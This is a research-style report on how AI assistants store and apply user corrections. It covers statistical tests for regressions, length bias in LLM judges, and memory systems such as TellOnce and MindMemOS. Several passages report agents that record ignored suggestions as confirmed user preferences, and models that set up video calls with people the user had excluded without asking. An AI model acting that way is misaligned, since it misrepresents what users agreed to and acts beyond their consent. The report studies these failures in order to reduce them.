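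The analysis also has to use the pairs. Suppose the testers run 300 incident reports both ways, and 15 are incomplete without the note and 27 with it. A test that treats these as separate samples gives a probability of 0.054 for a difference at least this large by chance, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the pairs might show that 12 reports were incomplete both times, 15 only with the note, and 3 only without it. If the note had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would be only 0.008.

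In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) developed a version of this test that checks only for deterioration. They also recommend dropping prompts whose results are unlikely to change, since these take compute to run but add no evidence. For example, a request for a one-word answer can reveal little about a preference for brevity.

These calculations assume independent prompts. Ten differently worded requests about the same outage are not ten independent cases, because a model that misses the cause in one will probably miss it in the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions made the standard error of one reading test about three times as large, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions.

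Sampling several replies to each prompt also helps, because it averages out their randomness. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. But more replies cannot make up for prompts that cover too few kinds of report.

Detecting a change in length takes far fewer prompts than detecting missing facts. If the average cut is as large as its standard deviation across prompts, the paired formula gives eight prompts, though a few more would be prudent with so small a sample. Testers can therefore check length across many kinds of task and save the larger test of completeness for those where replies became shorter. In Cahyono's experiments, most omissions came from shorter answers, so checking length first should still catch most omissions.

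If a team searches for a cause by testing 20 notes separately at the 5% level, and none has any effect, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can adjust for this. With one such adjustment, the strongest of the 20 results has to pass a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%.

A finding of no difference also needs a margin of error. If about 5% of reports are incomplete in each of two separate sets of 50, the comparison could still miss a true rise of 7 percentage points. Kaplan reports this margin with every finding of no change.

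### What can still go wrong

Model judges can confuse length with quality. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five models pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, so the right verdict was a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. A judge like Llama might penalise a complete channel post for being short, while one with the opposite bias could fail to notice that an incident report lacks detail.

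When one answer had been cut off, all five judges usually chose the complete one (88% to 100% of cases). This is only partly reassuring, because a fluent report that omits the cause is harder to spot than a text that stops abruptly.

In Zarei, Chang and colleagues' *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM judges compared summaries of news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, but only 57% when the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. Some of the preference for longer summaries may have been justified, since they can contain more information, but the study had no human verdicts to check this against. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the summaries also reversed up to 53% of one judge's verdicts.

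A list of required facts avoids much of this, because the judge checks one reply for one fact at a time. Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each criterion, letting judges answer "Unknown", and regularly comparing their judgments with those of human experts.

Averages can hide damage to a single type of task. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits did not change, although some traits had clearly shifted. Mitra and Mahmud's *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracked each answer separately as an automatic system revised prompts. On a legal test of 49 questions, the total number of correct answers changed by only one, while 13 to 17 answers switched between right and wrong. Some of these switches may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently on repeated runs. Running the test twice on an unchanged assistant shows how many random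 switches to expect.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) argues for judging a change by groups of similar tasks, because a single failure reveals too little and an overall score does not show which behaviour got worse. In the approach it builds on, a test fails if performance in any one group drops below a threshold. For the channel example, that would mean separate results for incident reports, contract summaries and handbook articles. Each group needs a large enough sample, so at 230 paired prompts per group, the three would need 690.

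A suite also becomes less informative when developers use it to guide their fixes. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, revised prompts improved accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points on questions used to choose between revisions, but only 5.2 points on new ones. After a team rewrites a note until the reports pass, it should test the note on outages that it has not used.

User complaints can reveal problems that no test covered, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, and notes that users rarely explain what went wrong. Users also find workarounds. Someone who keeps getting short incident reports may start adding "in full detail" to every request, or go back to writing the reports themselves, so complaints fall although the assistant has not improved. A company can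 check its records for signs of these workarounds, such as more requests for detail or fewer requests for reports. It can also check whether a random sample of reports, including ones nobody complained about, contains the required facts.

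## Keeping a correction within its scope

Mistakes about a correction's scope can arise when the user gives the correction, when the assistant stores it, and when the assistant decides whether it applies to a later task. They are easiest to prevent when the correction is given, because the user knows the reason for it.

### When the user gives the correction

The user in the channel example could write "Cut this to 240 characters, because this channel rejects anything over 250" instead of "cut this to 240". From the reason, the assistant can infer that it should also keep posts short on other channels with the same limit, but not that it should shorten an outage report. Adding "for this channel only" would make the boundary explicit, but would also exclude those other channels. That wording suits a true exception, but giving a reason works better when the correction should carry over to similar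 cases.

Developer documentation recommends giving reasons, though mainly to help models apply an instruction more widely. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, replaces the instruction "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. A model given this reason can also avoid other symbols that the engine can't read. It could equally infer that ellipses are fine in a printed document, but the guide doesn't mention this benefit.

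Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests stating the larger task, who it is for and what the result will enable. This context can keep the assistant from cutting too much from an incident report, even when a note about brevity is already in memory. If the user asks for a report "for the engineers who have to prevent the next outage", the assistant has a strong reason to include the cause.

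Some traits that make newer models easier to instruct also make careless wording riskier. Anthropic's *Get the most from Claude Opus 4.6* says the model picks up patterns from fewer examples than its predecessors, and advises users to explain the intent behind a rule. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 interprets prompts literally and thoroughly. A model that learns from one example may treat a one-off correction as a pattern, and a model that takes "keep replies under 240 characters" literally will apply the limit to reports too.

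Developers who write a correction into a system prompt need to consider every request it will accompany. In an interview that Willison (2026) published as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Anthropic's Cat Wu said her team had found instructions in Claude Code's prompt that were right about 90% of the time. One was to always verify changes to a user interface, which wastes effort when the change replaces one word on a button. The team rewrote it, explaining why running the app is often necessary and asking the model to do so after larger changes. Wu added that the new wording was probably still not good enough, because it did not define a large change. She recommends asking how a well-intentioned person could misread an instruction.

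Her colleague Thariq Shihipar said the team now gives the model more context and fewer prohibitions, partly because a firm prohibition can conflict with what a user asks for later. As a result, the prompt for the newest models is 80% shorter. Older models still get the full version because they are worse at judging when an instruction applies. A company that uses a cheap model for routine work may therefore need to state when a correction applies as well as the reason for it.

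### When the assistant stores it

A well-worded correction can still lose its scope when the assistant turns it into a note. TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built for coding agents, tries to prevent this by storing corrections as rules with a stated scope. It works in five steps, most of which use a language model:

1. The system reads the user's latest message alone and decides whether it might contain a lasting correction. In doubtful cases it assumes that it might.
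2. It reads the recent conversation to find out what the message refers to. It then works out what the user rejects, what they still accept and what lasting behaviour they may want, supporting each point with exact quotations from the message.
3. It treats this interpretation as a hypothesis and compares it with the user's words and the existing rules. It can keep, revise, replace or split a rule, add a new one, or store nothing.
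4. It saves the rule with its scope, conditions, exceptions and the feedback that supports it.
5. Where possible, it prepares a check that can later tell whether the agent followed the rule. It tries the check on three to nine invented cases, at least one of which lies outside the rule's scope.

If a reference is still unclear at the third step, TellOnce retrieves up to five passages from the session and tries once more. If it still can't determine the behaviour or its scope, it creates no lasting rule.

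The system distinguishes exceptions from changes of mind by how long the user means an instruction to last. Suppose a stored rule is to answer concisely. If the user says "be detailed this time", the agent should write a detailed answer and leave the rule unchanged. "From now on, be more detailed" changes the rule. An instruction such as "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" expires when the task ends, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" can become a project rule after one mention.

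In the channel example, "cut this to 240" concerns only the current draft, so TellOnce would probably store nothing. The next incident report would be unaffected, but next week's post would be too long again. If the user pasted in the shortened text without comment, TellOnce would have even less basis for a rule, because every rule must rest on the user's own words. This requirement prevents overgeneralisation from silent edits but causes some undergeneralisation. The user can avoid both by saying "In this channel, always keep posts under 250 characters."

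*MindMemOS*, the Huawei system that sorts corrections by how long they should last, does not store a task-temporary correction as a new memory, but may use it to fix or remove an older note that wrongly kept one-off information. It stores scenario-specific corrections with explicit conditions, and long-term ones as general facts, preferences or constraints. This approach would suit the channel limit well if the system classified the limit as scenario-specific. However, Huawei's experiments measured how well the system answers questions, cleans up conflicting memories and improves agents' skills, not how well it sorts corrections.

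MindMemOS's periodic clean-up merges redundant records, which could widen a correction's scope. Two notes about short posts on different channels might look redundant, and merging them into "prefers short posts" would drop the channels long after the system had stored them correctly. MindMemOS links merged records to their originals, so someone could at least trace the mistake.

Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 describes a simpler approach for developers who give the model a file for notes. It recommends telling the model to record why a correction mattered, save approaches the user confirmed as well as those they corrected, and delete notes that turn out to be wrong. For example, a note that the user approved a two-page outage report would show that their wish for brevity doesn't extend to outage reports.

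An assistant may also store a rule that the user never gave. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement and the user accepts it, limits it, later revises it or ignores it. In one, the assistant suggests choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user ignores the suggestion and asks when their passport expires. The memory system LangMem recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks". All four models in the experiment then followed this supposed preference when buying another book.

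Two complete agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, routinely made the same mistake. They recorded 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals they kept in memory as confirmed information or facts about the user. Something similar could easily happen after the edit to the channel post. The assistant might return the short version with the remark "I'll keep things brief from now on", and the user, busy posting it, might say nothing. A memory system that requires a quotation from the user, as TellOnce does, would have no basis for storing that remark.

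### How well scoped rules work

The Mem0 failure rate given in the first section comes from a test in which Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of giving agents a stored preference. They took 32 long transcripts of one user's work with coding agents over about two months and found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. They turned 19 of these into test tasks with 29 preference checks, and built the memories and rules from the other 123. They tested six models on the tasks.

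| What the agent received | Preference checks passed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit scope and checks | 70.1% |

Removing irrelevant rules made almost no difference. The improvement in the last row came from adding explicit conditions and checking the agent's work against them, but the comparison does not separate the effects of these two changes. The researchers chose only preferences that had caused repeated trouble, so the test contains no one-off corrections that an agent should ignore. It also reflects the habits of a single person.

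In the main experiment, three simulated users corrected agents during a set of learning tasks. The agents then worked on new tasks without further corrections. One benchmark, ClawArena, consists of long tasks in workspaces whose contents change. The tasks taken from MemoryArena concern travel planning. The table shows how often the agents broke a preference. PGMem was the best of the competing memory systems.

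| Model and benchmark | No memory | PGMem | All rules as text | Relevant rules as text | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8% | 73.6% | 54.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0% | 81.5% | 58.7% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 56.5% | 36.5% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
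| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 56.2% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 37.8% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

TellOnce had the lowest violation rate in every row, and its task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best competitor's. Much of the benefit came from the rules themselves, since pasting the whole list into the prompt beat PGMem in five of the six settings. Selecting the relevant rules lowered violations by only another 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points. Checking the agent's work and asking for revisions then lowered them by 15 to 16 points on ClawArena, but by less than 3 on MemoryArena.

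These figures are little help in measuring overgeneralisation, because the evaluator counts a violation only when an agent breaks a preference that applies. An agent that applied a rule for channel posts to an incident report would not be penalised unless the resulting short report broke another of the user's preferences or failed the task. The task scores probably wouldn't reveal the problem either, since they are based on multiple-choice answers, programmed checks and travel plans. An agent could therefore score well by applying every rule everywhere. For the same reason, the small gain from selecting relevant rules may understate how useful selection is.

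A separate test of which instructions TellOnce stores is more informative. The researchers wrote 192 instructions, of which 120 should become lasting rules, 48 apply only to the current task, and 24 have unclear triggers. Using Gemma 4 31B, the system rejected all 48 temporary instructions, held back all 24 unclear ones and accepted 113 of the lasting ones. No errors in 72 cases is still compatible with a true error rate of about 4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 held back only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions, so the result depends on the model. The wording of these instructions also indicated how long they should last, which an unexplained edit does not.

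TellOnce selected rules for a new task less accurately as its library grew. With 47 rules in the library, 84.8% of the rules it selected applied to the task, and it found 93.3% of the rules that applied. With 497 rules, these figures fell to 70.2% and 80.0%. Overgeneralisation and undergeneralisation can therefore both get worse as an assistant learns more about its user.

### When the assistant uses it

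An assistant can apply a correction too broadly even when it has the user's exact words. In another scenario by Chen and colleagues, the assistant offers to turn on video for future calls, and the user answers, "Yeah, for calls with Leah only." Four models later received the full conversation and a request to arrange a call. All four correctly set up video for a call with Leah, but three also did so, without asking, for a call with Priya, the user's editor. One of the three, DeepSeek-Flash, referred to the earlier restriction while applying it to the wrong person.

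The researchers measured this with pairs of requests, one inside the limit and one outside it. A model passed a pair only if it acted on the first request and asked for confirmation on the second. With the full conversation in the input, the pass rate was 5% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 30% for Qwen3.8-Flash and 43% for DeepSeek-Flash. These models are all small or inexpensive, and stronger ones may do better.

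Recording what the user had agreed to helped some models. When their input listed only the assistant's proposals, Qwen passed 17% of the pairs and DeepSeek 12%. When it also included the user's response to each proposal, they passed 37% and 42%. Adding instructions on how to act on this information lowered both to 33%. Gemini stayed near zero throughout.

Chen and colleagues then built an add-on called the Grounding Layer. It keeps a list of arrangements with their scope and the dialogue that supports them, and compares the agent's plan with this list before consequential actions. They compared it with a control that had the same authorisation rules and access to the original dialogue, but no list. With the list, DeepSeek passed 57% of the pairs, compared with 37% without it, while Qwen showed no significant difference. An add-on like this can stop an agent from sending a message or paying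 a deposit. It may not help with the outage report, because writing three lines of text would hardly be a consequential action.

A product can also change how it presents memories to the model. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped memories under headings such as health, finance and employment instead of presenting them as one list. They tested this on seven models with *PersistBench*, the benchmark for memories that leak from one part of a user's life into another.

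| How the model received memories | Leakage, average | Useful memories missed or misused |
|---|---|---|
| One list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Eleven fixed headings | 5.7 points lower | 24.4% |
| Headings that a model could add to | 8.8 points lower | 20.7% |
| Only memories similar to the request | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Flexible headings helped every model and did not stop any of them from applying useful memories. As in the earlier tests on *PersistBench*, filtering by similarity reduced leakage but caused severe undergeneralisation. A second level of headings gave a smaller improvement of 4.2 points, so more detailed sorting isn't necessarily better.

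For the channel example, the result depends on the heading. "Prefers short replies" under "communication style" would look as relevant to an outage report as it does in a plain list. The heading "posts for the product channel" would restore the lost condition, but the system that assigns headings can choose it only if the note, or something linked to it, still mentions the channel. Hannoon and colleagues likewise found that headings worked best for memories that clearly belong to one domain.

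People often want an assistant to work with them differently at work and in private life, for example in how much it explains or whether it asks before acting. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such *interaction preferences* with four simulated users over 99 sessions each. The users revealed their preferences only by reacting to what the assistant did. Afterwards, the assistant had to apply the right preference in new situations.

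Three systems that retrieve memories by similarity did no better than an assistant without a memory, which chose correctly about half the time. In a sample of their inputs, only 7 of 334 contained a preference that applied. A search for memories similar to "write up Tuesday's outage" will tend to find earlier outages, not a complaint about how the assistant writes. These systems may rarely apply a preference too widely because they rarely find one.

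A memory file that the assistant read in full raised accuracy from 49.6% to 59.2%, but did not help it tell work from private life. The users had 18 preferences that differed between the two contexts. The assistant got both versions of a preference right 14.4% of the time with the file and 21.8% without any memory, and in 26.9% of cases it applied the preference for one context to the other. For example, one user asked in a private session to work on one task at a time. The file listed this as a general rule, and three of the four models applied it at work, where the user wanted the assistant to organise several topics together. When Li and colleagues gave the models the right preference for each context, they chose both correctly 99.5% of the time, so the difficulty was in learning and retrieving which context each preference applied to.

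The assistant did not always reply correctly even when it chose the right setting. When told that the user wanted terse answers or no explanation of its reasoning, it often wrote more than it should. Across these two settings and three other difficult ones, 60% of replies succeeded when the assistant had chosen correctly, compared with 95% across all other settings. These overlong replies contrast with the drastically shortened ones in Cahyono's experiments.

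Another safeguard is to let current instructions override stored ones. TellOnce gives the agent a fixed reminder that the user's latest request and any required format take precedence over learned rules. If the user asks for a full report, that request overrides the rule about brevity. The reminder doesn't help when a user types "write up Tuesday's outage" without mentioning length, as most people would. A company could address this with an incident report template that has fields for the cause and the remedy. The required format would then override the brevity rule every time, without anyone having to remember the conflict.

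### Where to put a correction

Many products let users set a correction's scope by choosing where to give it. Wu writes that Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for the workplace chat service Slack, remembers preferences that someone states in a channel and applies them to later posts there. If a team tells it to investigate outages but not warnings, it does so for everyone in the channel. A channel would therefore suit the 250-character limit, which also applies to everyone who posts there, but it would be a poor place for one person's taste in writing, because that would affect colleagues too.

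The table lists several places to put a correction and the corrections that belong in each. Except for Claude Tag, these places are the features of Claude, Claude Code and similar assistants that the first section describes.

| Where the correction goes | What it affects | A correction that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The request, with "this time" | The current task | A shorter draft for a reader in a hurry |
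| A shared channel, in Claude Tag | Later posts in the channel, for the whole team | The channel's character limit |
| A Claude Code rule tied to certain files | Work on those files | The layout of release notes |
| A project's instruction file | Everyone who works on the project | A ban on new dependencies |
| A personal instruction file | All of one user's projects on a machine | Cleaning up temporary files |
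| A saved memory outside any project | The user's later chats | The spelling of "Anderson" |

A correction can still affect tasks outside some of these boundaries, as the first section described. After adding a rule, it helps to test a request that the rule should not affect.

If an assistant has saved the note "prefers short replies", the user can usually edit or delete it. Deleting it stops the assistant from shortening incident reports, but the assistant also loses what it had learned about the product channel. It is better to rewrite the note as "Posts in the product channel must stay under 250 characters". ChatGPT users may also need to state the corrected preference in a chat and then test it in a new one, because ChatGPT's summary of its memories can be incomplete.

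### What a narrow scope costs

An assistant that stores fewer corrections needs more reminders. TellOnce failed to accept 7 of the 120 lasting instructions in the test above, and would also miss many corrections that users never put into words. Someone who shortens a post for the same channel every Friday may reasonably expect the assistant to notice. *MindMemOS* aims to detect such patterns by reviewing recent sessions in the background, but every inference from repeated behaviour brings back some risk of overgeneralising.

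Asking the user can resolve the uncertainty, but too many questions are a burden. Wu told Willison that people dislike it when Claude Code finishes two of five parts and asks whether to continue. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, asking for confirmation is the right answer whenever an arrangement does not cover a request. A product that followed this policy for every email and report would soon annoy its users. One question right after the correction can save many later ones, as the earlier calculation of the value of asking showed, but only if the assistant stores the answer together with its scope.

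Narrow rules also multiply, and they can conflict. A user might have one rule requiring short channel posts and another requiring the cause of every outage. Both apply to a channel post about an outage. TellOnce shows its checker the other rules selected for the same reply, so that the checker doesn't treat material required by one rule as a breach of another. Keeping related rules consistent is harder. In a test with 16 real corrections, the system chose the right kind of update 15 times, and in 13 of those it also chose the right existing rule. Most of the errors involved several rules with similar meanings.

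A long list of rules takes up space in the model's input, too. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code warns that the model's performance degrades as its context window, the text it can take in at once, fills up. Selecting rules for each task saves space, but the system misses some relevant rules as the library grows. Checking whether the agent followed the rules requires more model calls, and Zhou and colleagues did not equalise this extra computation when they compared TellOnce with other systems.

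An assistant can limit these problems by starting with a narrow rule, whose mistakes are usually easier to notice, and widening it when the user makes the same correction elsewhere. This requires the assistant to update its rules correctly, which current systems do not do reliably. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, each user changed five settings during the four months. The assistant with the memory file chose correctly both before and after a change only 25.4% of the time, compared with 11.2% for an assistant without a memory.
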